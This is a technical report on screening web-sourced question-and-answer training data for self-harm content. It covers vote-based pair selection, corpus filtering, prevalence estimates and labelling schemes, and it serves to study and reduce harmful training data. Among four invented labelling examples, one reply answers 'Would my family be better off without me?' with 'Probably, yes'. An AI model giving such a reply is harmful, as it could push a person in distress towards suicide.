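# Screening web-sourced question-and-answer training data for self-harm content

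## What web question-and-answer data is and how models are trained on it

Language models learn to write by predicting text, and most of that text comes from the public web. Much of the web consists of people asking strangers for help and getting answers. Some answers encourage the asker to self-harm or explain how to do it. Screening means finding these answers before a model trains on them, and deciding what to do with them.

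Text about self-harm is often harmless and sometimes helpful, so this report distinguishes three terms. "Self-harm content" is any text about suicide, self-injury or disordered eating, whether harmful, neutral or supportive. Screeners look for a narrower category, the "harmful answer", which encourages self-harm or gives usable help in doing it. A "disclosure" is a person's account of their own distress or self-harm, which need not harm readers. A filter that removes all self-harm content will remove supportive replies as well as harmful ones.

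### From thread to pair

A forum thread begins with a post that describes a situation or asks a question. Other users reply, and any reader can vote a reply up or down. Reddit is a large discussion site divided into topical forums called subreddits. Its top-scoring replies are taken to be the advice that users found most helpful, and *TuringAdvice* (2020), a test of machine-written advice, interprets the votes this way.

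A question-and-answer pair is one question with one answer, which a dataset stores as a single training example. When a question has several replies, the dataset's developers therefore have to choose which to use. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) chose by votes. It took threads from the subreddit "Explain Like I'm Five" and kept a question only if it and at least one of its answers each had at least two more upvotes than downvotes. The highest-scoring answer became the reference answer, which produced 272,000 pairs. In 63% of the threads, another answer also met the vote threshold, so a developer who wanted more data could include those answers too.

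That is a low bar. Fan and colleagues say it ensures that at least one person other than the author read the thread and found it appropriate. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues, 2021) describes what a stored record contains in a later, three-subreddit version of the dataset: the question's title, any longer text beneath it, the subreddit's name, and a list of answers with their scores. The curators removed usernames and added no labels of their own. The record has no field for a moderator's warning or a user's reply objecting to an answer, so a screener using it sees less than the forum's readers saw.

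Votes carry some information about which answers people prefer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 10,350 questions for *AdvisorQA*, most of them from the subreddit LifeProTips, with an average of 8.9 answers and 164.2 upvotes per thread. When they asked people to compare the top answer with the one ranked last, people agreed with the votes 83% of the time. When the comparison was with the runner-up, they agreed 67% of the time. But votes measure helpfulness as a particular forum understands it. Of the 9,350 training threads, 1,350 came from a sister forum whose rules permit only unethical advice, and users there vote up the unethical advice they find most useful. A high score therefore shows only that the forum's readers liked the answer.

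It also matters whether people label whole threads or individual replies. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online advice about technology-facilitated abuse, includes toxicity scores for 10,845 individual Reddit comments and cautions that one thread may contain both supportive and harmful comments. A single label for a whole thread is therefore of little use to someone who will train a model on one reply from it. A screener also needs to read the question, because "Go for it, you won't regret it" is harmless as a reply to someone considering a pottery class but dangerous as a reply to someone considering self-harm.

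Language models write some question-and-answer pairs by rewording forum discussions. In *An Empirical Analysis of Fine-Tuning Large Language Models on Bioinformatics Literature* (2026), the researchers scraped a bioinformatics forum and used Google's Gemini model to turn each discussion into structured questions and answers. The paper doesn't cover self-harm, but the technique is general, and a rewritten answer can lose the words that would flag it while keeping its substance.

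People can screen a small collection by reading all of it. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which compares human and machine advice on well-being, three researchers screened all the Reddit items and excluded those about self-harm or acute crises. The collections that supply most training text are too large to screen this way.

### Common Crawl and its filtered versions

Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages that a small California nonprofit has been gathering since 2008. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, puts its size at more than 9.5 petabytes and stresses that it is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it. Because the raw archive contains too much hate speech, pornography and boilerplate, developers filter it before training or use a version that someone else has filtered.

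C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus", is one such version, made by Google's parent company Alphabet. Its makers filtered pages with simple rules and dropped any page that contained a word from a crowdsourced list of obscene words. According to Baack, the list mainly targets pornography, but filtering with it also removed innocuous pages from LGBTQIA+ communities.

FineWeb is a newer and much larger collection. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built it from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, and it had 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) when they described it in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). It has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).

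Developers commonly begin cleaning the data with a blocklist, a list of words or web addresses used to decide which text to remove. The address lists in *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus of 39.1 billion documents, target spam and adult sites, not general advice forums that contain a few harmful answers.

Forum pages make up a recognisable part of what remains. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a Common Crawl corpus into 24 formats. One is "Q&A Forum", which covers sites such as Quora and Stack Exchange; Reddit falls under "Comment Section". They then searched for the mixture of pages that would best prepare a model for MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge. The mixture they found gave extra weight to question-and-answer forums and to pages about science, history and health, where the health category includes mental health. A developer who tunes a corpus for test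 scores may therefore unintentionally raise the share of pages where people ask about self-harm.

### Three ways to train on an answer

**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next token slightly more probable, whether the passage is good or bad. The pretraining mix for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from Common Crawl. One harmful answer is a tiny fraction of that, but it may have more influence than its length suggests, because the developers repeat their highest-rated web text up to seven times. They rate the text with a classifier, a model trained to score or label text, and they trained it partly on ELI5 answers as examples of good writing. The classifier scores quality, so a clearly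 written harmful answer could rate highly.

The Olmo developers keep ready-made question-and-answer pairs out of pretraining. They argue that such pairs are too scarce to matter at that scale and have an outsized effect on test results. They save the pairs for "midtraining", a shorter stage on about 100 billion selected tokens. Reddit posts and comments that a language model has rewritten as multiple-choice questions make up 5.9% of the midtraining mix. The posts and comments come only from academically relevant subreddits, which already screens the content to some extent.

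**Fine-tuning** is later training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to shape how the model answers. From question-and-answer examples, the model learns to give similar answers to similar questions. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models to imitate the better of each pair of answers, and found that it helped to compute the training signal only on the answer's tokens. With this method, the question is only a prompt, and the model is trained to produce the answer even if it is harmful.

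Fine-tuning sets are also far smaller than pretraining sets. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining and 37.5 billion unique tokens afterward. The same answer would therefore make up a share of the later set about 213 times as large as its share of the pretraining set. A larger share doesn't necessarily mean more influence, and experiments are needed to show whether a handful of bad examples changes a model, but the difference is a reason to screen fine-tuning data more strictly.

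**Preference data** consists of two answers to one question, with a mark to show which is better. The Anthropic researchers made such data from votes. For Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, they scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, and added a point if the asker had accepted it; an answer with negative votes got −1. They then drew two answers with different scores, and ended up with 5.8 million training pairs. A second model, the preference model, learns to give each answer a number *r*, and training reduces this loss:

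L = log(1 + e^(r_worse − r_better))

If the model scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the better answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two. Developers can then use the scores to steer a language model towards high-scoring answers.

The effect of a harmful answer depends on whether it is the preferred or the rejected answer in its pair. A rejected harmful answer is useful because it trains the model to score such text low, and a filter that deletes it removes that training signal. A preferred one trains the model to score such text high. A harmful answer can become the preferred one through votes alone, or because both answers in the pair are harmful and it is better written. The training method also matters. Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuning on their partly unethical threads made two models more helpful but less harmless. PPO,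 which trains a model against a separate scorer, widened that gap, while DPO, which learns directly from the ranked pairs, recovered most of the lost harmlessness.

### Training on a page and looking it up

Many systems also search for pages when a user asks a question, and give the model what they find along with the question. This is called retrieval, and it leaves the model unchanged. Fan and colleagues trained their models on Reddit answers and also provided for retrieval. For each question, they fetched the 100 most relevant Common Crawl pages, excluding Reddit, and condensed them into a supporting document.

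Access to a web page may make a large difference to what a model can answer. In *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025), models that had to answer questions about web pages without seeing them were right less than 12% of the time. Filtering training data affects only what a model learns, so it does not stop a system with web search from fetching a harmful page. Blocking that page in a search engine also does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

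### Measuring a filter

Suppose a dataset holds 100 question-and-answer pairs. Careful readers have established that 10 contain harmful answers, and an automated filter flags 12.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all examples that are harmful (here 10 of 100, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of flagged examples that are harmful (8 of 12, or 67%). *Recall* is the share of harmful examples that the filter flags (8 of 10, or 80%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless examples that the filter flags (4 of 90, or about 4.4%). If the developer deletes everything flagged, the 88 examples left are the *retained set*, and 2 of them (2.3%) are still harmful.

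Precision depends heavily on prevalence, so small, tidy test sets are misleading. If the same filter, with the same recall and false-positive rate, screens 100,000 pairs of which 100 are harmful, it catches 80 of the harmful pairs and also flags 4,440 harmless ones. Its precision drops from 67% to under 2%.

All of this assumes that someone knows which pairs are truly harmful, but people disagree about that. *Annotator agreement* is the extent to which independent labellers give the same label. Suppose two people label the 100 pairs, each calls 11 harmful, and 8 of these are the same. They agree on 94 pairs, but two people who each picked 11 pairs at random would agree on about 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and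 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works with more than two labellers and with missing labels.

### The order of the work

Screening starts with the choice of sources, since a forum left out of the dataset doesn't need to be filtered. The Anthropic researchers restricted their Reddit data to subreddits they thought had the best content, but these still included forums for relationship advice and social skills, where people in distress may well post.

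The next step is to write rules that separate a harmful answer from a disclosure, a recovery story or a blunt but caring reply. People label a sample using these rules, and if they often disagree, the rules are revised before the labels are used. The labelled sample is then used to choose and test a filter, which may be a blocklist, a classifier, or an LLM judge (a general language model instructed to label text according to the written rules). Only the automated filter processes the whole collection, which can be very large. The web portion of Olmo 3's data, for example, contained 9.7 billion documents after the developers removed duplicates.

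After the filter runs, someone has to draw a fresh sample from the text it did not flag, because any harmful content it missed will be there. Finally, the developer can delete the flagged text, rewrite it, or keep it with a label that marks it as harmful. In preference data, the developer can also mark a harmful answer as the rejected one in its pair.

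## How self-harm answers get into the data and how common they are

Some people who write harmful answers mean well but are wrong, some are joking, some are being cruel, and some belong to a community that approves of self-harm. A developer who copies a thread gets the text and perhaps a score, but rarely any sign of the writer's motive. The motive still matters because voters and moderators are probably more likely to stop an openly cruel reply than a kind but dangerous one.

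### Who writes harmful answers

Sincere bad advice is hard to spot because it has the same tone as good advice. It appears even on forums whose members care about accuracy. When Fan and colleagues checked 500 pairs from ELI5, 94.5% of the top-voted answers fully addressed the question, which leaves about 27 that did not. A bad answer to a science question explains something poorly, but a bad answer to a question about losing weight may recommend an extreme diet that the writer believes in. McMillan-Major and colleagues warn users of ELI5 that its answers are opinions, not ground truth, and that people may lose sight of this when a model gives them similar answers without context. Yahoo! Answers, a general question site that has since closed, had fewer checks. *Don't Downvote A$$$$$$!!* (Cannon, Crouse and colleagues, 2021), a study of Reddit's advice forums, describes it as unmoderated and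 often factually wrong.

Jokes cause a different problem. A forum's regulars may recognise that a reply telling someone to hurt themselves is sarcastic, but a question-and-answer pair omits the surrounding conversation. Cannon and colleagues predicted that opening posts would attract more votes and comments if they were outlandish or if the poster argued with commenters. If that is true, and also applies to replies, a joke has a fair chance of becoming the top answer. Real hostility varies a great deal by forum. McMillan-Major and colleagues note that harassment is a serious problem in parts of Reddit, yet a 2015 analysis found very little toxicity in the science forum that supplies part of their version of ELI5.

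Some communities permit harmful advice or exist to share it. AdvisorQA draws mainly on LifeProTips, which allows only safe advice, but Kim and colleagues added its unethical sister forum so that other researchers could study how to train a helpful model safely when some of the data is bad. As a result, about 14% of the training threads are unsafe. This figure can't be used to estimate how common harmful answers about self-harm are, because unethical advice covers far more than self-harm.

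Communities that promote disordered eating are more closely related to self-harm. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft survey of web training data, classes pro-anorexia communities as harmful, along with pages that romanticise suicide methods. A high score there is, if anything, a sign that an answer is harmful. Developers can drop a whole forum if they know about it, but in a web crawl they first have to find such forums among many thousands of sites.

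Mental-health forums are the hardest source to screen, because harmful answers are mixed in with disclosures and supportive replies that a developer may want to keep. *When AI Gives Advice* reviews earlier research on peer support, which found that empathetic replies from volunteers help people and that moderation keeps them coming back. It also found that volunteers often need training in basic mental-health literacy. An untrained volunteer may agree with someone's hopelessness out of sympathy, or describe their own self-harm in more detail than is safe. Mendu and colleagues give the example of a long thread about self-harm techniques in which only a small part of the text is dangerous.

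### Deleted posts and archived copies

Moderators can remove a harmful reply from the live site, but an archive may already hold a copy. The threads in ELI5 came from Pushshift, a service that published bulk copies of Reddit. The dataset contains each answer and its score as they were when Pushshift copied them, so it does not reflect later downvotes or removals. McMillan-Major and colleagues give no count of removed posts, so this route could account for many harmful answers or very few.

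Common Crawl snapshots similarly preserve each page as it stood on the day of the crawl. *Olmo 3* draws on 104 snapshots from mid-2013 to late 2024, so its raw pool can hold several versions of one thread. Its deduplication keeps the most recent of any near-identical pages, which should favour versions that moderators have already cleaned up.

How well this works depends on the size of the deleted reply. The developers break each page into overlapping three-token sequences. They divide the number of sequences that two pages share by the number that appear in either, and treat the pages as near-duplicates if the result is about 0.8 or higher. Suppose a moderator removes a reply containing 100 of a thread's 1,000 different sequences. The two versions score 0.9, so only the cleaned one is kept. If the reply had contained 300 of the sequences, the score would be 0.7 and both versions would be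 kept.

The old version also stays in the data if moderators took down the entire thread, because no newer version exists to replace it. The developers also split their 12.7 billion pages into 32 batches and looked for near-duplicates only within each batch, so this step keeps both versions of a page if they are in different batches.

### Why votes are a weak safeguard

An answer needs only one upvote to reach a score of 2, the minimum for ELI5, and that vote could come from someone in the same distress as the asker. A score also hides disagreement. Cannon and colleagues collected 977 popular posts from Reddit's relationships forum, with an average score of 87 and an average of 83% positive votes. A post with those numbers would have about 109 upvotes and 22 downvotes, but a dataset that stores only the score would not show the downvotes.

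The same threshold can also be stricter in one forum than in another. In another advice forum, where people ask whether they have behaved badly, popular posts had an average score of 4,430. That figure is for opening posts, and replies may score lower, but a cut-off of 2 would probably achieve little in a forum that busy.

The developers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, filtered pairs from Stack Exchange more strictly. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a model was trained on a given text, they kept a pair only if it had an accepted answer, at least 3 votes for the question and at least 5 for the answer. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the model, lists 2.48 million documents from this source. Requiring an accepted answer makes sense for programming questions, because the asker can try the answer and see if it works. But someone asking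 about self-harm is in a poor position to judge the answers and may accept the most dangerous one.

AdvisorQA has far more votes, with an average of 71.4 for the top answer. Kim and colleagues think this many votes averages out most abuse. They found a lot of noise further down the ranking and attribute it to a first-mover advantage, in which early replies gain votes for reasons unrelated to their quality.

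The underlying problem is that nobody asks voters about safety, and more votes would not solve it. Kim and colleagues trained a small model to predict votes, then examined 300 comparisons in which it disagreed with OpenAI's GPT-4 about which of two answers people had preferred. Annotators tended to attribute the preference to empathy, practicality or creativity when the vote-trained model was right, and more often to ethics, readability or constructiveness when GPT-4 was right. Part of this difference comes from including the unethical forum in the training data. Even so, the qualities that win votes do not protect against self-harm content, since a harmful answer is more dangerous when it is warm and practical.

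Experts and voters can disagree about ordinary advice too. In *When AI Gives Advice*, professionals such as teachers and counsellors ranked model-written advice above the most upvoted Reddit comments, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. The posts were about self-discipline and excluded self-harm, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that the most upvoted answer may not be the one that helps the asker most.

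Votes are probably still somewhat useful for screening. On a well-run general forum, readers will probably vote an openly cruel reply below zero. They are much less likely to do so with sincere bad advice, and in a community that approves of self-harm, they may upvote harmful replies.

### Forum threads in an open training corpus

Training corpora can contain large amounts of forum text. *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 377 million Reddit documents, or 89 billion tokens. The Reddit-based quiz questions in Olmo 3's midtraining mix come from the Reddit-to-Flashcards collection. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, generated the collection's 370 million documents from pairs of posts and comments, and about 101 million of them went into the mix. The developers kept the collection because, in a trial run, it raised the model's MMLU score by 3 points compared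 with training on web pages alone.

The restriction to academically relevant subreddits should exclude most forums where people in distress ask for help. But it selects subreddits by topic, so a psychology or medicine forum could qualify, and people may well describe their own distress there.

When GPT-4o mini rewrites an answer, it may soften or leave out a dangerous suggestion. It may also present one user's opinion as the correct option in a quiz question, with no sign that it was an opinion.

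The developers filtered the ordinary web pages in Olmo 3 differently. They started with 252.6 billion documents and removed 2.3 billion (0.9%) because their web addresses contained words on blocklists used by earlier projects. They removed far more because of their form: 103.4 billion for being too short or too long, 56.5 billion for the symbols they contained, and 32.1 billion for internal repetition. A well-written harmful answer on a general advice site could pass all of these checks if its web address contained no blocklisted words.

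### The survey of three million pages

Mendu and colleagues measured harmful content in web data by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o to label one million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The prompt covers five categories of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. Within each category, a page is "safe" if it is unrelated to the harm, "topical" if it discusses the harm neutrally, and "toxic" if it promotes the harm or gives instructions.

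The self-inflicted category is somewhat wider than this report's definition of self-harm content because it also includes substance abuse. Topical pages include recovery programmes and clinical guidelines for eating disorders. The results for this category are below, with the toxic total for all five categories in the last column.

| Dataset | Self-inflicted harm: toxic | Self-inflicted harm: topical | All categories: toxic |
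|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.9% | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| C4 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | 1.6% | 1.3% | 3.9% |

In a sample of a million pages, these shares amount to roughly 9,000 toxic pages on self-inflicted harm from Common Crawl, 4,000 from C4 and 16,000 from FineWeb. Self-inflicted harm was the largest of the five toxic categories in FineWeb, accounting for about two-fifths of all toxic pages. In Common Crawl, sexual content was the largest category, at 2.2%.

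Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents would still include almost 4 million such pages if the true share were only a tenth of the C4 figure.

### Why quality filtering can raise the share

It may seem odd that FineWeb, a filtered dataset, has a higher share than the raw archive. But filtering changes the number of harmless pages as well as the number of harmful ones. Let *p* be the share of harmful pages before filtering, *h* the fraction of harmful pages that survive, and *s* the fraction of other pages that survive. The share afterwards is

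*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

and this is higher than *p* whenever *h* is greater than *s*. Take a million pages, of which 9,000 are harmful. A filter that removes 30% of the harmful pages and 60% of the others leaves 6,300 harmful pages among 402,700, which is 1.6%. The filter has removed 2,700 harmful pages and still left a dataset with a higher concentration of them.

Mendu and colleagues' comparison of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb fits this pattern. Common Crawl has more shopping pages, which quality filters discard. C4 and FineWeb have larger shares of news, health, law, and "people and society" pages. The researchers say this is why neutral discussion is more common in the filtered datasets, but harmful answers are also likely to appear on health pages and in personal writing. A filter that favours clear explanations may favour advice in general. The keyword filters target hateful and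 sexual language. Toxic sexual content falls from 2.2% of pages in Common Crawl to 0.9% in FineWeb, while toxic content about self-inflicted harm goes up.

Filtering can also lower the share, as in C4. Taken at face value, the figures imply that pages with the toxic self-inflicted label were about 1.8 times as likely as other pages to survive FineWeb's filtering, and less than half as likely to survive C4's. C4's rule against obscene words may remove many angry or despairing threads, but this is a guess. The samples may also cover different years, in which case some of the difference comes from changes in the web rather than the filters.

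### How far to trust the figures

Errors in the labels matter much more than sampling error, which is small with a million pages per dataset. For the 0.9% figure, the margin of error from sampling alone is about 0.02 percentage points.

To test their prompt, Mendu and colleagues had two in-house experts label 491 pages by hand. The experts agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 across all the categories. But only 12 of the 491 pages were toxic pages about self-inflicted harm. On these, the prompt had a recall of 0.83, and its precision for the category was 0.59, the lowest of the five categories. These scores are consistent with the prompt flagging 17 pages, 10 of them correctly, and missing 2. With so few pages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.78 for precision and from 0.55 to 0.95 for recall.

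A quick correction multiplies the flagged share by precision and divides it by recall. This lowers the share from 0.9% to about 0.6% for Common Crawl, from 0.4% to 0.3% for C4, and from 1.6% to 1.1% for FineWeb. But it assumes, without good reason, that the prompt is as precise on random web pages as on the test pages. Precision depends on prevalence, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with pages about harmful topics.

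If 7 of the 479 other pages in the test set were false alarms, the false-positive rate is about 1.5%. At that rate, false alarms alone would more than account for the 0.9% in Common Crawl, and the true share could be close to zero. The false-positive rate in Common Crawl is surely lower, because an average web page is much easier to recognise as harmless than a page about eating disorders. If false alarms came only from neutral pages about self-inflicted harm, which are rare, the true share would be close to the published 0.9%. The test set is too small to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

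The recall figure may also be too high. To find candidates for the test set, Mendu and colleagues first ran a broader GPT-4o prompt over a million Common Crawl pages, which narrowed them to about 50,000. They report that this broader prompt caught all of the roughly 200 pages they had found through search engines. Harmful pages that it missed in the crawl, perhaps because their wording was indirect, had little chance of reaching the experts. The prompt being tested uses the same underlying model and might miss those pages too.

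Some of the pages that the prompt labelled toxic may not encourage self-harm. Mendu and colleagues report that extreme dieting and suicidal ideation (thinking about suicide) together make up 91% of the toxic cases in this category. A page on which someone describes suicidal thoughts may be a disclosure that encourages nobody, but the researchers don't give separate figures for the two topics, so these cases can't be subtracted. They told the model to distinguish discussing harm from promoting it, but a precision of 0.59 suggests that it often failed. Toxic pages also outnumber neutral ones by more than two to one in Common Crawl, which is surprising given how many sites offer help and information. In the hand-labelled test set, neutral pages outnumbered toxic ones by 38 to 12, but the researchers chose those pages for variety, so the ratio is not an estimate for the web.

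Harmful pages about self-harm, disordered eating and substance abuse probably make up between a very small fraction of a percent and about one percent of these datasets, though the share in FineWeb could be a little higher. The survey covers only English.

### From pages to pairs

These figures are for web pages, but a question-and-answer dataset is measured in pairs. Suppose a developer collects 100 forum pages, each with one question and ten replies, and one page has one harmful reply. The prevalence is 1% by page, but 0.1% if the developer makes a pair from every reply. If the developer keeps only the top-voted reply from each page, the prevalence is 1% if the harmful reply is one of those kept and zero otherwise.

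The mix of sources matters at least as much. Most web pages are not forums, and a shop page or sports report almost never contains a harmful answer. The share of harmful answers could be many times the web average in pairs from mental-health or dieting forums, and almost zero in pairs from a programming site. So no conversion factor can turn the survey's percentages into a prevalence for pairs.

Average rates can also hide clusters of toxic pages. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, point out that surveys based on samples, including that of Mendu and colleagues, may miss rare but important clusters. Suppose a community that promotes self-harm has 10,000 pages in a corpus of 10 billion. A random sample of a million pages would contain one of them on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Those 10,000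 pages may still matter, especially if a developer later selects data by topic.

Altemir Marinas and colleagues propose searching everything instead. They indexed more than 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, a multilingual collection. They tested their system with slurs, obscene words and misinformation, but not with self-harm. Matches still need to be checked, because a search for a harmful claim can return pages that refute it. When they searched part of an English collection for "vaccines cause autism", the top result was a parenting page explaining that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism. A search for phrases about suicide would presumably return many prevention pages.

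## Writing the labelling rules and having people apply them

The people who write the rules first have to decide whether a label records how much danger the text's writer seems to be in or how much harm it could do to a reader. Screening needs labels for harm to readers, because a model trained on an answer may give similar answers to its users. Most older datasets of text about suicide instead have labels for danger to the writer.

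### Risk to the writer or harm to the reader

Researchers built the older datasets to help moderators and clinicians find people in danger. *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums* (Yates, Cohan and Goharian, 2017) uses 1,227 labelled posts from ReachOut, an Australian support forum for young people. A green label means moderators need not act, amber and red mean they should, and crisis means they should act immediately. *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018) uses a scale from no risk to severe risk for people who had posted in SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people who have suicidal thoughts or are worried about someone else.

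Newer datasets often label posts by the writer's level of risk. In *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), a psychiatrist rated 516 SuicideWatch posts on four levels. The lowest covers posts with no clear sign that the writer is at risk, including general references to suicide and supportive messages to others. The highest covers recent or imminent attempts. Each level corresponds to a clinician's next step, from making resources available to calling for emergency care. Krishnan and colleagues warn that a writer's risk and a text's harmfulness are "not interchangeable constructs", even though researchers use the term suicide content detection for identifying either one.

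Such a scale would probably give a low rating to someone who calmly encourages a stranger to self-harm, since that person may be in no danger, and a high rating to someone in despair who encourages nobody. Krishnan and colleagues found a hint of this difference between a writer's risk and the harm a post could do when they ran their posts through OpenAI's moderation service, which gives separate scores for self-harm in general, for the writer's intent and for instructions. The general score tended to rise with the psychiatrist's rating, but the instructions score barely changed, perhaps partly because few posts on a crisis forum contain instructions. Still, a filter trained on ratings of writers' risk would probably remove disclosures and keep many harmful answers.

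Some datasets mix the two kinds of label. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 13,312 segments of Chinese group chats into six classes. Five describe the state of one person in the chat, from no risk to a suicide attempt, and the sixth covers inducing others to suicide or verbally abusing them. The sixth class, about 11% of the segments, is useful for screening. But each segment has only one label, and it would take two to record that a person is both at risk of suicide and a danger to others.

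### Five levels or three

In *Harmful Suicide Content Detection*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a Korean benchmark (a fixed set of labelled test examples) with five levels for rating harm to the reader. The table compares these levels with the safe, topical (neutral) and toxic categories that Mendu and colleagues used for web pages.

| Korean level | What it covers | Nearest label in the three-way split |
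|---|---|---|
| Illegal | Text that actively encourages suicide or helps someone with it | Toxic |
| Harmful | Legal text that clearly tends to cause suicide or self-harm among the general public | Mostly toxic |
| Potentially harmful | Text that may trigger some readers but leave others unaffected or even help them | None |
| Harmless | Prevention messages and neutral information about suicide | Topical |
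| Unrelated | Everything else | Safe |

The distinction between illegal and harmful posts matters to a Korean moderator, who would report illegal posts to the police and harmful ones to the website, but much less to a dataset developer, who would probably remove both. The distinction also depends on local conditions, since the rules exclude suicide methods with a foreign cultural background from the illegal level on the grounds that Korean readers feel emotionally distant from them. A language model may have users anywhere, so a developer who borrowed these rules would need to drop that exception.

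The middle level is the most important difference between the schemes. It holds 163 of the benchmark's 452 items, more than any other level, and its subcategories include personal accounts of self-harm, memorial pages, dark humour and advice on hiding signs of self-harm. With only three labels, a labeller has to call each of these neutral or toxic. Mendu and colleagues' examples of neutral text are formal resources such as clinical guidelines, which are little help in judging a personal account of despair.

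Labellers can use a middle level to avoid a decision. A developer who can only keep or delete a pair still has to decide what to do with the pairs labelled as middle. It makes sense to decide this before labelling starts, since labellers will draw the line more carefully if they know whether those pairs will be kept or deleted.

The Korean "harmful" level is also wider than the category of harmful answers. It includes posts that reveal suicidal thoughts and may prompt them in others, so some disclosures count as harmful. It also includes any request for a method of self-harm, even if nobody answers it. Such a request, paired with a reply that declines and offers support, is a good training example, so a pair shouldn't be labelled harmful just because its question is.

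### Four invented pairs

In the first pair, someone asks, "Has anyone else stopped enjoying everything?" The answer is a disclosure: "Yes, since the spring. Some nights I think about not being here, and I haven't told anyone."

In the second, someone asks, "Does it ever get easier?" The answer is a recovery story: "It did for me. I used to hurt myself, then I told my sister and started seeing a counsellor. That was two years ago."

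The third example contains harm-reduction advice, which tries to limit the damage when a person isn't ready to stop. The question is "I can't stop hurting myself yet. What should I do for now?" and the answer is "See a doctor about any injury, even a small one, and ask a friend if you can call them at night."

In the fourth, someone asks, "Would my family be better off without me?" and the answer is "Probably, yes."

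The table shows one reasonable way to label these answers, using the Korean levels for harm to the reader.

| Answer | Risk to its writer | Harm to a reader, answer alone | Harm to a reader, whole pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Suicidal thoughts | Potentially harmful | Potentially harmful |
| Recovery story | Low | Harmless | Harmless |
| Harm-reduction advice | No sign of risk | Unrelated | Harmless or potentially harmful |
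| "Probably, yes" | No sign of risk | Unrelated | Illegal or harmful |

A developer who removed answers according to the writer's risk would delete the disclosure first and keep "Probably, yes".

The disclosure has the same label in both columns, but labellers could disagree about it under the Korean rules. Those rules class neutrally worded personal accounts as potentially harmful, and accounts that stir up suicidal thoughts in others as harmful. A labeller can't see what a text stirs up in other people. A rule about the text itself would be easier to apply, with an answer counted as harmful if it recommends self-harm, presents it as a solution, or explains how to do it. This disclosure does none of these, so it is not a harmful answer.

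The Korean rules place recovery stories at two levels. Stories of hope and recovery count as harmless, while personal experiences of self-harm told in the context of recovery count as potentially harmful. Two careful labellers could therefore label the same story differently without either making a mistake. The rules could prevent this by making the label depend on how much detail the story gives about the self-harm.

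The harm-reduction answer would be ordinary health advice if its question didn't show that it is about self-harm. A labeller who sees the question has to judge whether the answer mainly keeps the person safe or mainly helps them continue self-harming. Park and colleagues give a similar example, a post about treating self-inflicted wounds, which their experts labelled potentially harmful. The experts reasoned that hiding the signs of self-harm can be part of recovery but can also stop other people from offering help. The invented answer is easier to judge because it directs the person to a doctor and a friend.

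The fourth answer contains no word related to self-harm, so a labeller who saw only the answer would have no reason to flag it.

The question can also make an answer less harmful. "You'd be doing everyone a favour" looks like encouragement by itself, but after "What's the cruellest thing anyone has said to you?" it is an account of being bullied. Wang and colleagues describe a chat in which someone wrote explicitly about suicide, but experts judged the risk to be low because a friend's next message showed that the person had just lost a game. When the researchers removed the surrounding messages, most models' scores fell, by a modest three points or so out of 100 for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those scores concern risk to the writer. Removing the context could have a larger effect on judgements of harm to the reader when answers are very short.

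Labellers should therefore judge each question-and-answer pair as a whole. But they should see only what the dataset will store, or they may excuse a cruel answer because a later reply, which the model won't be trained on, shows that it was a joke.

### How experts made the Korean labels

Park and colleagues first collected 43,244 posts, mostly by searching for keywords related to suicide. They took 13,104 of these from Naver Knowledge iN, a Korean question-and-answer site, and the rest from Twitter, support forums and two discussion boards about depression. A keyword search works well for finding text that openly discusses suicide, but it would find a reply like "Probably, yes" only if it also covered the question.

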